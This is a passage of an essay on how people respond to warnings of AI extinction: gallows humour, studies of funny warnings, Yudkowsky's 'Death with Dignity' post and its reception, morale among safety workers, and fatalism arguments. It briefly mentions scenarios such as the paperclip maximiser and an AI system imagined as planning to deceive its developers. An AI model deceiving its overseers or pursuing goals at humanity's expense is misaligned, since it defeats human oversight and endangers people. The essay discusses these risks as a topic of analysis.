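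The paperclip jokes come from a 2003 thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. His point was that an AI could destroy humanity without hating anyone. In 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz turned the idea into *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player is the AI. In 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that an Anthropic employee had sent OpenAI's offices thousands of paperclips in the shape of OpenAI's logo.

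On 30 December 2022 a Twitter user called Tetraspace posted a drawing of two shoggoths, shapeless monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. One represented GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The other wore a small smiley-face mask and represented the same model after people had trained it to give agreeable answers. The joke is that this training only puts a mask on the monster.

P(doom) started out as half-joking jargon on internet forums about AI risk. By December 2023, the *New York Times* reported, people in Silicon Valley were using the question "what's your p(doom)?" to break the ice. Enrico Fermi made a similar joke before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, when he offered colleagues bets on whether the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, was annoyed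 at the time but later wrote that Fermi's talk had calmed people's nerves.

Many people joke that they say "please" to chatbots so that the machines will spare them after the uprising. In April 2025 someone on social media wondered how much OpenAI spent on electricity because of this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, replied, "tens of millions of dollars well spent--you never know". In December 2024 the publisher Future surveyed more than 1,000 Americans and Britons for its website TechRadar. Among American users of AI, 67 percent said they were polite to it, 55 percent because it was the right thing to do and 12 percent in case of an uprising.

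That is about one in six of the polite users (12 / 67 = 18 percent), but some of them were surely joking with the pollster rather than frightened. The survey also seems to have offered only two reasons, since together they account for everyone who was polite. Someone who says "please" out of habit would then have had to choose between a moral principle and a joke.

### Why people joke about a threat

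The sociologist Antonin Obrdlik gave the classic account of gallows humour in 1942, after seeing how Czechs joked about the Nazis who had occupied their country. He argued that the jokes kept up people's spirits and their will to resist, and could wear down the occupiers. He treated gallows humour as a measure of morale, and its disappearance as a sign that people had become indifferent or had lost the will to resist. On this view, campaigners should worry more if the public stops joking about AI than if it jokes constantly.

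Obrdlik relied on what he had heard and seen. He did not compare people who joked with people who didn't, so he could not show that joking strengthened anyone. Perhaps only people who still had the will to resist felt like joking. The Czechs also had an enemy to laugh at, and repeating a joke about Hitler was risky, whereas posting a picture of a shoggoth is not. The closest parallel in AI is the delivery of paperclips to OpenAI, because that joke was sent to the company it mocked.

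Psychologists more often treat humour as a way of coping with feelings. Sigmund Freud's example was a man being led to his hanging on a Monday who remarks that the week is beginning nicely. In 2012 Andrea Samson and James Gross asked people to make jokes about upsetting photographs. Joking made the participants feel better, and good-natured jokes helped more than mean-spirited ones.

In the terms used for fear appeals, a joke that only makes someone feel better is fear control. But feeling better can also make it easier to keep paying attention to a danger. If a comedian halves Daniel's dread of the subject, Daniel may sit through ten minutes on AI when he would never have read an article about it. The historian Aaron Sachs makes this argument about climate change in his book *Stay Cool*. According to WORT, a Wisconsin community radio station that interviewed him, he thinks dark comedy can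 give people the resolve to face the facts.

In 2010, Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren proposed the benign violation account of humor, in which people laugh when something seems wrong or threatening and, at the same moment, seems harmless. If either perception is missing, the joke fails. McGraw and colleagues tested this by asking people to rate jokes about Hurricane Sandy, which hit the American east coast in October 2012, at intervals over about 100 days. The jokes became funnier as the danger receded, then less funny as the storm stopped mattering to people.

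If this is right, extinction feels too close to Daniel for him to laugh at the tax-return joke, and his bored neighbour doesn't laugh either, because it doesn't feel like a threat at all. The people who laugh are somewhere in between, so laughter at AI doom is a sign of some concern but also of some distance from it. A pollster can't tell from laughter whether a person's concern is growing or fading, because people moving in either direction may laugh equally hard at the same joke.

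Late-night comedians seem to recognise that joking has limits. *When Jokes Won't Do* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes how hosts stop joking at moments of crisis, as Jimmy Kimmel did when he wept on air after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. Comedians still joke about AI extinction, perhaps because it has not killed anyone.

### Do funny warnings persuade?

Jokes may weaken a warning because the audience treats it as "only a joke", a response researchers call message discounting. Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne tested this in two studies in 2007. In the first, 212 students read one of four monologues by the political comedian Bill Maher. Students who found the monologue funnier liked Maher more, read more closely and argued against the message less, but they also discounted it more. In the second, 204 students read a text based on Chris Rock's comedy. The researchers varied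 how funny it was and whether they told readers it came from Rock. The funny versions produced more discounting than the serious ones and were no more persuasive immediately afterwards.

A week later the comic text had become more persuasive, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people remember the content of a message longer than their reason for dismissing it. A student may remember a point about race or politics but forget that it came from a comedian. Someone who laughs off a sketch about AI could therefore be slightly more worried a month later, and researchers who questioned her only right after the sketch would miss the change.

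In 2008 Dannagal Young compared late-night political jokes with "unfunny translations" of them, according to Bakadesuyo's *Does humor mentally disarm us?* (2011), a blog post that reproduces her summary. Participants listed their thoughts after reading. Those who had read the jokes examined the arguments less critically, partly because they discounted them. Humor could therefore help a warning about AI with people who would otherwise look for flaws in it, such as the conservative listeners who dismissed the July 2026 script as conjecture, though letting an argument pass because it was funny is not the same as accepting it.

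Humour can also make a problem seem less important. McGraw, Julie Schiro and Philip Fernbach showed people matched pairs of public service announcements, one funny and one not, and people thought the social issue was less important to solve after the funny one. This is the effect campaigners against AI risk have most reason to fear.

The experiments on climate change are the closest to AI, because climate change is also a large danger that lies partly in the future and beyond any one person's control. In *Pathways of influence in emotional appeals*, Skurka, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned a large group of young adults to a frightening, funny or purely informative video about climate change, or to a control video. Inside the Greenhouse's *Can climate change humour spur political engagement?* describes an actor playing a television weatherman who talked about heavy rain,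 droughts, wildfires and flooding, with the same information in each version. Compared with the control video, the frightening and funny videos both raised people's intentions to take part in climate activism, but only the frightening one directly raised their estimate of the risk.

This at first suggested that a joke can move people to act without scaring them. *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults* (Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, 2022) then reported a preregistered repeat of the experiment, with the same videos and questions and a similar sample. Neither main effect appeared again. The only result that held up was that the funny video raised perceived risk among the youngest viewers, aged 18 to 21. The original effects may have been due to chance, or young people's views of climate change may have changed so much between the studies that the videos had less effect.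 Views of AI are changing at least as fast, so results from a 2023 test of AI jokes might not hold in 2026.

The type of joke matters as well. *Kimmel on Climate* (Skurka, Niederdeppe and Nabi, 2019) used a segment in which Jimmy Kimmel attacked the Republican politician Sarah Palin over climate change. According to CIRES, an environmental research institute at the University of Colorado, Skurka edited it in four ways to separate Kimmel's humour from his indignation. The segment could affect young adults' views of the risk under some conditions. But Republicans' and Democrats' views ended up closer when the humour was left out, perhaps because Republicans heard the jokes as an attack on their side.

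Becker (2019), in *Using humor to engage the public on climate change*, compared two satirical videos in an experiment with 141 people. One, from *The Onion*, pretended to believe that global warming is a hoax. Viewers thought about it and argued with it more than the other video, from the Weather Channel, which made fun of both believers and sceptics. Viewers quickly discounted the Weather Channel video. The experiment suggests that a joke with a clear point makes people think more than one that mocks everybody, but with so few people it could reliably detect only large differences, of about half a standard deviation or more.

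All these studies made people watch or read. Outside a laboratory, a warning has to find an audience first:

total effect = number of people who watch × average change in each.

Suppose 100,000 people watch a serious video about AI catastrophe and their concern rises by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. A funny video raises concern by 0.05 points, but a million people watch it. The serious video adds 20,000 points of concern in total and the funny one adds 50,000. If the funny video instead made people even slightly less concerned, its larger audience would increase the total loss of concern.

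### Comedians and the warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Comedians took up both within weeks. On 21 September Jon Stewart devoted most of his opening piece on *The Daily Show* to AI. The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart has a terrifying theory about Trump's AI obsession* (2026) describes how he played clips of conservative commentators dismissing worries about AI's use of resources, lost jobs and hacking. He asked what they would say if the AI's name "wasn't Claude but Pedro", then showed the same people accusing immigrants of taking resources and jobs.

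Five days later, on *Saturday Night Live*, Jane Wickline played Amodei as a man with two personalities, one media-trained and the other out of control. *I Urge You to Urge Others to Watch the 'SNL' Segment* (Pearl, 2026) picked out the line in which her Amodei calls AI a tool for building weapons and adds, "I urge you to urge me to stop."

Journalists disagreed about what the sketch meant. *SNL Roasts Anthropic's Dario Amodei As Stuttering, Double Talking Doom Hustler* (Strange, 2026) took it as a sign that the public no longer believes the doom "marketing" of Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei portrayed on Saturday Night Live* (Combs, 2026) suggested that worry about AI had become mainstream. Pearl found the sketch "soothing", which fits the coping account of how worried viewers react. Yann LeCun, who thinks the fears are nonsense, replied to a clip of it with laughing emojis,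 according to 凤凰网's *美综艺节目恶搞Anthropic CEO* (2026), a Chinese report based on a *Business Insider* article.

Pearl and LeCun probably laughed at different things. The sketch is as funny to someone who thinks Amodei is building something terrible and can't stop as it is to someone who thinks he is putting on an act. Neither Strange nor Combs had any evidence about viewers, and a few television writers are a poor sample of the public. The sketch mocks both the warning and the company that ignores it, which makes it more like the Weather Channel video than *The Onion*'s. If Becker's result applies here, viewers would have discounted the sketch quickly.

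Stewart's piece of 5 October made a clearer point. The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart confronts AI's cuddly little avatar of destruction* (2026) reports that he asked why the country couldn't just slow AI down instead of letting companies with a conflict of interest regulate themselves. When he showed Senator Ted Cruz saying that he would rather any killer robots were American, Stewart suggested, "No killer robots?" A joke can propose a remedy as easily as a serious warning can. But the piece ended with an animated version of Meta's cuddly AI mascot threatening to attack water systems and launch missiles if people didn't give in nicely, so viewers who had just heard that AI could be slowed down were left with a joke about having already lost.

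Stewart also interviewed Coxon, whose warning he had been joking about for two weeks. *This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined* (Previty, 2026), a celebrity news site's report titled with Stewart's words, describes him as stunned, which suggests that he found it harder to joke when he sat down with Coxon.

### Dismissing the subject or raising it

A joke about AI doom may let people dismiss the threat, or it may be the only way they can bring it up. The second possibility deserves more weight than it usually gets, because it is awkward to tell friends over dinner that everyone they love might die. The sociologist Joan Emerson observed the same difficulty in a hospital in the 1960s, where patients and staff used jokes to raise subjects they weren't supposed to discuss, such as death. The person who made the joke could always claim not to have meant it. The listener could laugh and move on or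 answer seriously, which helped decide whether the subject was open.

On Emerson's account, the effect of Joanna's post depends partly on how her friends respond. If one of them asks whether she is really worried, the tax-return joke has started a conversation about AI extinction that she might never have started otherwise. If they all reply with jokes, it has made the subject seem a little more ridiculous. Yudkowsky's April 2022 post urging readers to "die with dignity" also left them to choose between taking it seriously and treating it as a joke, since he published it on April Fools' Day.

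Young's unfunny translations suggest a rough way to sort the jokes, by whether a listener who took the plain-worded version seriously would learn anything or have anything to do. The table applies this to the jokes above. Its last column is a judgement, since nobody has measured the effects.

| Joke | In plain words | Likelier effect |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | An AI could destroy people while pursuing a harmless goal | Raises the subject |
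| Shoggoth with a mask | Training may make an AI polite without making it safe | Raises the subject |
| "What's your p(doom)?" | How likely do you think catastrophe is? | Raises it if someone asks for reasons |
| "No killer robots?" | Governments could choose not to build them | Raises it, with a remedy |
| Wickline's Amodei | The man who warns about AI is also building it | Either |
| "Please", in case of an uprising | I am slightly nervous, or pretending to be | Mostly dismisses it |
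| Robot overlords | They will win, so I surrender | Dismisses it, or makes resignation sound sensible |

The jokes that raise the subject also need the most explaining. The shoggoth meme makes no sense to someone who doesn't know about Lovecraft or how companies train chatbots, so it mainly circulates among people who already know the argument. It may remind those who are worried that others are too, as Obrdlik thought the Czech jokes did. The overlords joke needs no explanation, so it reaches far more people, but they learn the least from it.

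Researchers could test this sorting with Young's method by randomly assigning people to a joke, its plain translation or something unrelated, then asking them to estimate the risk with and without government action. Because of the sleeper effect, they would have to ask again a week later, and find out whether anyone had talked about AI in the meantime. If people who saw the overlords joke thought catastrophe less preventable than those who read "I surrender", the humour itself would be encouraging fatalism. If the two groups gave the same answers, any harm would come from the idea of surrender, and campaigners would not need to worry about the humour.

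## How did readers respond to the call to "die with dignity"?

Some readers of Yudkowsky's April 2022 post said it had upset or demotivated them, and others said it had persuaded them to work on AI safety. Nobody counted either group, and the evidence consists of several hundred comments from people who chose to reply, a few essays, and what Yudkowsky's institute did next. The post still matters because Witte's model predicts paralysis when a threat is extreme and people hear that no remedy will work, and the post comes close to that case.

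### What Yudkowsky advised

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had spent years on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He wrote that humanity would not solve it, or even try very hard, and so would not survive. He imagined researchers at DeepMind finding signs that a new system might be planning to deceive them. Their managers would ask what to do, nobody would know, and the project would continue because the signs were uncertain and rivals were close behind.

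He thought people who believed this would struggle to keep working, because doubling a chance of roughly zero still leaves roughly zero. He therefore suggested that they stop hoping for survival and try to help humanity die with more dignity, meaning after a more serious attempt to save itself. He also defined dignity exactly, as humanity's log odds of survival, so a person can add dignity only by making survival more likely. He answered "Don't be ridiculous" to an imagined reader who asked whether dignity meant accepting death and not fighting.

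Much of Yudkowsky's post warns against acts of desperation. Someone with a clever scheme may decide to act as if it will work, because otherwise everyone will die. Yudkowsky objected that people rarely reason this way only once. Someone who assumes three things, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent, and those plans may be useless in every other world. He advised readers to prepare for good surprises without betting on a particular one.

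He also warned against lying or breaking other ethical rules to save the world. He argued that people are bad at foreseeing the harm such acts do, and that if good people lie, nobody will believe them when a real chance appears. When a commenter suggested desperate gambles, he replied that a failed gamble could destroy the futures that still had hope.

### Counting in bits

The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Each doubling of the odds adds one bit:

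bits gained = log₂(odds after / odds before).

Going from a 1 percent to a 2 percent chance multiplies the odds by (2/98) / (1/99) ≈ 2.02, which is 1.01 bits. Going from 50 to 67 percent multiplies them by (67/33) / (50/50) ≈ 2.03, which is 1.02 bits. The two gains are almost equal in bits, although the first is 1 percentage point and the second is 17.

Counting this way makes sense if people's contributions multiply. Suppose the chance of survival starts at 1 percent and seven people each double the odds.

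| People who have contributed | Chance of survival | Points added by the latest person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | – |
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.9% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 7.5% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 13.9% | 6.4 |
| 5 | 24.4% | 10.5 |
| 6 | 39.3% | 14.8 |
| 7 | 56.4% | 17.1 |

All seven people matter equally, because if any one of them had stayed at home, the chance would have ended at 39 percent instead of 56. Yet the first person seems to achieve almost nothing and the seventh a great deal. Measuring in bits gives the first person equal credit as soon as she acts, which is when she is most likely to give up.

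The measure doesn't make her work more valuable if the other six bits never come, and Yudkowsky told readers not to count on them. Without them, her bit raises the chance of survival by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that is still 80 million lives in expectation, so anyone who thinks in expected lives has a reason to work without the idea of dignity. The idea is meant for people who need to feel that they are making progress.

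Bits are also a poor guide to when to work hardest, since gaining one saves about 17 times as many expected lives when the chance of survival is 50 percent as when it is 1 percent. Yudkowsky accepted this, saying he had worked hardest when he thought the chance was around 50 percent. He had burned himself out to some degree, and was now taking some time off and trying a little less hard.

The measure is no use to a strict fatalist. Marta puts the risk at 60 percent whatever anyone does, so she thinks nobody can add bits by improving the odds. Yudkowsky's advice works only for people who think effort makes some difference, however small. A pollster could easily mistake such people for fatalists, because someone who thinks action would cut the risk from 99 to 98 percent has a perceived preventability of one percentage point.

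### Which part was the joke?

Yudkowsky published the post on April Fools' Day, under a title announcing that the institute had adopted a "Death With Dignity" strategy. At the end, an imaginary reader asks whether it is all a joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, but that it may also be a preview of what he will need to say later, and he tells the reader to decide by working out what is true.

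Many readers could not tell what Yudkowsky meant. A colleague explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed, that only the title and the answer to the post's last question were jokes. The colleague wrote that the title was funny because neither a high p(doom) nor a way of staying motivated is a strategy. By the colleague's account, the rest was sincere, though Yudkowsky was speaking loosely when he put the chance of survival at 0 percent. Yudkowsky had already written about dying "with more dignity" in a discussion published in November 2021.

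The colleague also told readers not to conclude that the institute had given up on reducing the risk, required its researchers to think in terms of dignity, or would stay pessimistic even if the evidence improved. Its leading researchers did mostly think the chance of success was very low, but views among the staff varied more. When the colleague surveyed the staff a year earlier, the five who replied put the risk at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent.

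Someone replied that confusion was unsurprising when the post contained a joke about which parts were jokes. A frightened reader could take the post's last answer as permission to stop worrying, and Yudkowsky seems to have expected that some would. He wrote that people who were moved by reassuring experts would probably be happier believing them.

### Tears, anger and new recruits

One reader said the post had brought them to tears and asked for guidance on coping with the idea that humanity is doomed. They guessed, without data, that the subject badly hurts between 10 and 40 percent of the researchers who deal with it every day. Another thought the post amounted to giving up and wanted nothing to do with it. A third could not understand why so many people had voted for it.

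Other readers instead decided to act. One had assumed that experts would deal with the problem. After learning how little they had achieved, he planned to spend four days thinking about alignment and then perhaps continue as a hobby. Another said the post had made them decide to reorient their life "somewhat radically". People who announce such plans in a comment may not carry them out, and few people in the petition experiment carried out theirs.

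The thread has more than 540 comments, many of them by people arguing with one another. Readers who closed the page in distress, or who shrugged and stopped working on AI safety, are the least likely to have commented. Most commenters also already followed the subject, so their reactions don't show how the public would have responded. One mentioned a brother who dismissed AI risk largely because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist and his followers as something like a cult. People who disbelieve the warnings, as he did, seldom join the discussion.

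*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short defence of the post, sets out three ways for people to keep working on a project they expect to fail. They can change their psychology, which is hard. They can persuade themselves that they will probably succeed, but a false belief may distort their other judgements. Or they can change their goal from surviving to improving the odds, as Yudkowsky proposed. Below it, a commenter called this an old attitude and compared it to that of soldiers who expect to lose a battle and resolve to fight to the last breath.

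The same commenter argued that people who find the attitude harmful won't adopt it. But the distressed readers were upset by the forecast, and rejecting the attitude wouldn't make them forget it. Soldiers also differ from the readers in having orders, comrades and a visible enemy, so they seldom have to wonder what fighting would involve. A climate activist who replied to the post said despair had become a serious threat to their movement, and that the movement had reduced burnout by training members to cope. In their experience, people could find a hope that led to action without being optimistic.

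### Ladish's alternative

Jeffrey Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's aim but disliked the slogan. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022), he pointed out that an internet search for "dying with dignity" brings up terminally ill people who choose to end their lives. He preferred an idea from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game. If a player has one draw left and two of the 40 cards in her deck would save her, she will lose 95 percent of the time, but she should play so that drawing either card wins her the game.

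Ladish said that this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's and differed only in mood, since a player is still trying to win. He was very confident that the talk of dying was bad for him, but much less sure that his own phrase would suit other people. He reported that a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail had hurt the researcher's motivation. This is the most direct evidence that the message discouraged an expert, but it is second-hand, and Ladish said he did not know how large the effect was.

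His critics objected that card players know what is in their deck, whereas nobody has a list of the ways to survive advanced AI. Someone who mistakes the one plan they can think of for the only way out may take terrible risks for it and spoil better plans they never noticed. Plans that do enormous damage are also much easier to devise than plans that solve the problem, so a slogan that inspires many good plans could still do harm if it inspired a few reckless ones. Ladish replied that people drawn to destructive schemes tend to be bad at carrying them out, and that he worried more about people not looking for good plans at all.

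In the same discussion, a defender of Yudkowsky's phrase argued that it is easier to judge which of two plans is more dignified than which is more likely to prevent extinction. He admitted that the phrase would make little sense if this were not true. Nobody has tested his claim, and nobody can check afterwards how much a research paper improved humanity's odds of survival.

The argument about attitudes has continued. *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*, from April 2025, lists several essays on the subject, including one against using "dignity points" as motivation. Its writer had just published *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, about what people who expect catastrophe should believe, do, attend to and feel. The writer had recently become a parent and doubted that the child would live to be a teenager, but the family was still making plans. The mother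 had written to their daughter that they hoped to give her a good childhood.

### The charge of spreading despair

The best-known critics of such messages are LeCun, then at Meta, and François Chollet, then a researcher at Google. They were reacting, apparently in 2023 or 2024, to messages from the chat server of the campaign group PauseAI, not to Yudkowsky's post. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* describes members who wrote of "months of grief", trouble sleeping and eating, and six months of panic about saving their family.

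LeCun argued that people who hear such prophecies feel helpless, become depressed and wait for their fate. But he thought fear could also direct energy towards solutions. In Witte's terms, he was claiming that AI doom messages produce fear control when they could produce danger control. Chollet said he sometimes heard from people so sure AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years that they had stopped saving for retirement.

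The messages show that some people suffered badly. They are weaker evidence of paralysis, because their writers had joined a group that campaigns to stop the development of advanced AI. A critic of the group also chose which messages to share, and admitted that not all its members felt the same way. LeCun himself complained that a small number of well-funded radicals had too much influence over governments, which suggests that those people had not given up. He could be right about both the paralysis and the influence if the warnings energise a few campaigners and discourage many other people, but nobody has counted how many were discouraged.

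Stopping retirement saving is an ambiguous sign of fatalism too. Chollet had also heard from people who had stopped because they expected AI to make everyone rich, and a person who expects to die can stop saving and give the money to campaigners instead. On forums where people discuss AI risk, one person who had come to expect advanced AI much sooner described counselling and antidepressants, but also a career change into AI and donations to reduce the risk. Another, whose account is much closer to what LeCun described, put p(doom) at about 90 percent within 20 years and had become too depressed to take a job as stressful as the last one.

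TIME's *Yann LeCun* reports that LeCun has likened fears of extinction to an "apocalyptic cult". He later said in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) that a small proportion of high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction. He gave no figure or source. If he is right, some of the harm may come from predictions about jobs, so a survey would have to ask about the two fears separately.

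### What Yudkowsky's institute did next

Two months after the post, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He wrote that none of the difficulties was impossible to overcome if scientists had a hundred years and unlimited attempts, but he was pessimistic about what people would do in the time available.

Some readers took the phrase as surrender, but in March 2023 Yudkowsky called publicly for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had assumed the idea had no popular support, but that not even trying to say what ought to be done seemed to lack dignity.

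The institute also changed direction. *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its first since July 2022, announced that public communication and policy had become its top priority. MIRI had grown more doubtful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop the most advanced development for a very long time. A reader who replied to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* had wanted this change for a while, but wondered whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge and optimism about alignment could do such different work.

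In February 2025 the institute put *The Problem*, a free introduction to the danger, on its website, and in September Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, someone from the institute said it had never tried anything like the book and its publicity, and that more such experiments would follow. Soares was still making the case at Harvard in March 2026.

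Belief in near-certain doom therefore did not paralyse the people who wrote about it, even over the long term. According to the colleague's comment, the *Financial Times* had reported Soares's view in 2014 that there was only a 5 percent chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI, and he went on to lead the institute.

All this is consistent with Witte's model. As it would predict, the institute became more active after it found a remedy in which it had more faith. Its staff also had skills, salaries, colleagues and an audience, so their efficacy was far higher than that of someone who read the post alone. The institute's record refutes the claim that a very high p(doom) always makes people give up, but it is weak evidence about readers without such advantages.

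### Morale among people who work on AI safety

If AI doom messages spread helplessness, people who think about them every day might feel helpless. In 2026 Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, surveyed people working on AI safety, other threats to human existence, animal welfare and similar causes. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. He described the results on a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

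| Difficulty | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

Few respondents seemed to have a clinical disorder, but 52 percent said that psychological difficulties had at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving. The most common difficulty was being unable to stop working. Hopelessness, the one closest to fatalism, was among the less common. These respondents seem more prone to exhaustion than to fatalism.

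Fear of extinction may not be the main cause of the distress. When *Nature* surveyed more than 7,000 postdoctoral researchers in 2020, 51 percent had considered leaving science because of mental health concerns related to their work. Greenberg's 45 percent is no higher, and with about 80 answers it would have a margin of error of 11 points even if his sample had been random. In online discussions of his results, some people argued that academics suffer from poor pay and insecure jobs, which well-funded AI safety workers avoid, so similar distress among those workers suggests that the subject itself is the cause. Others replied that many AI safety workers go from one short fellowship to the next and have much the same insecurity.

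Rodriguez (2026), who hosted the podcast, reports that some respondents felt less anxious after they began concrete work. This fits the idea that people act on fear when they believe their actions can help, although people whose anxiety was already easing may have found it easier to start. Greenberg's advice to listeners resembles Yudkowsky's, but he thinks anyone certain of doom is overconfident. He recommends the attitude of a patient who accepts that an illness is probably terminal and does everything to improve the odds.

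Greenberg's results would miss anyone who had already quit in despair. A better survey would follow the same people for several years, record their p(doom) and perceived preventability at the start, and keep questioning those who leave. It could be large enough to be useful, since *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) drew on answers from about 125 alignment researchers. It would also have to ask leavers for their reasons, which may not be despair. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, thinking that current methods would be enough to keep AI under control.

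## Is resignation ever a reasonable response?

Ancient philosophers argued about whether people should bother trying to affect what is bound to happen. In *On Fate*, written in 44 BC, the Roman statesman Cicero describes what they called the idle argument. According to this argument, if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, calling a doctor won't help. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. The argument was called "idle" because anyone who accepted it would never do anything.

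Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, thought that fate governed everything, but he didn't think this made effort pointless. He argued that fate often settles an outcome together with the steps that lead to it. If Laius is fated to have a son, he is also fated to sleep with a woman. In the translation on the Logic Museum website, "calling in a doctor is just as much fated as recovering". Ferreira (2012), in *Is Diogenianus (apud Eus., Praep. Ev. VI 8) a Source*, translates another of Chrysippus's examples, in which someone predicts that the boxer Hegesarchus will finish a match unhurt because he guards himself so well. It would be absurd for Hegesarchus to conclude that he can fight with his arms down.

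"AI is inevitable, so why bother?" can be the same mistake. Marta might reason that if a catastrophe is coming, her letter can't stop it, and if it isn't, nobody needs her letter. But letters may be among the things that decide whether it comes. The error is easier to see with numbers. Inés thinks that enforced limits on AI would cut the risk from 30 to 5 percent. Say that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and the limits 10. An idle reasoner would object that the limits waste 10 units if the catastrophe is coming and 10 units if it isn't. The expected costs are

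without limits: 0.30 × 1,000 = 300

with limits: 0.05 × 1,000 + 10 = 60.

The idle reasoner has forgotten that the limits change how likely the catastrophe is.

### When inevitability is more than a slogan

Chrysippus allowed that some outcomes don't depend on what people do, such as Socrates' death on a certain day. Ferreira reports David Sedley's suggestion that Chrysippus meant every route open to Socrates led to death on that day, so that if he had escaped from prison he might have fallen ill on the road. Susanne Bobzien objects that a patient could then say the same of his illness and not call a doctor. Her objection also applies to someone who says that an AI catastrophe will come whatever people do. That person isn't making a logical mistake, but needs a reason to think that every route ends in catastrophe.

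Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, offer such a reason for the automation of all human work. They argue that inventions appear once the technologies they depend on exist, whoever is working on them. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on different continents. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The paper argues that if one company declines to automate work, another will do it, and that a country that bans automation will fall behind. It says nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas could replace it, but many countries built nuclear weapons because nothing could replace them.

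These examples are good evidence that no single inventor can hold back a technology, but weaker evidence that governments acting together can't. The three also cite failed attempts to control printing, industrial machinery and encryption software, all of which people could copy or smuggle fairly easily, whereas the most advanced AI needs enormous numbers of specialised chips. Nuclear weapons are the better comparison, and most countries have never built them.

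The essay is also about automation, which its writers welcome, and full automation could arrive without a catastrophe. They concede that people can delay a technology. They also run a company called Mechanize and end the essay by advertising for engineers to speed automation up, so they clearly think its timing can change. Delaying something inevitable can be worthwhile, as when a doctor postpones a patient's death by thirty years, and delaying automation could be very valuable if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

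Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people have steered technology before and may be able to do so again. The two sides mostly interpret the same history differently. Fisher and Severini (2025) see the main debates about AI's future the same way in *Making AI Inevitable*, as philosophical disagreements about technological change more than disputes about material facts.

### Three claims that people run together

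A person who says "there's nothing to be done" about AI may mean that she can't change the outcome, that no group can, or that the catastrophe is going to happen. For each claim, the table gives a case in which only that claim is true.

| Claim | A case in which only this claim is true |
|---|---|
| I cannot change this | A shopper in the 1980s fears for the ozone layer. She can't save it, but governments acting together can, and they do. |
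| No group can change this | In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov has minutes to judge a computer's report of incoming American missiles. Nobody else can step in, but he judges it a false alarm, and no war follows. |
| This will happen | A man with a curable tumour will die because he won't see a doctor. He could go, and his family could take him. |

Petrov's case is a counterexample only if "group" means people acting without him. Hardly anyone is ever in his position, so for nearly everyone, if no group can change an outcome, they can't either. But one person's inability to change an outcome doesn't mean that no group can. Many people correctly see that on their own they can't change what happens with AI, but wrongly conclude that people acting together can't either.

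The claims also justify different responses. If no group can prevent a catastrophe, trying to prevent it is pointless, though people might still prepare for it or comfort one another. The claim that it will happen does not justify any response by itself. The man with the tumour should see a doctor even if everyone who knows him would bet that he won't. Someone can also hold one claim about AI without the other. Owen thinks that no law can change the risk, but he puts it at 20 percent, so he expects humanity to survive.

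"No group can" may also mean "no group will". The political theorist Catriona McKinnon, in *Climate Change* (2014), borrows a test from the philosopher David Estlund: a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. By this test, a man who can't bring himself to be less selfish is still able to be less selfish. Governments that refuse to sign an AI treaty may likewise be able to sign one. But unless Marta and others can change those governments' minds, the refusal is as real an obstacle for her as any other.

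### The case for giving up

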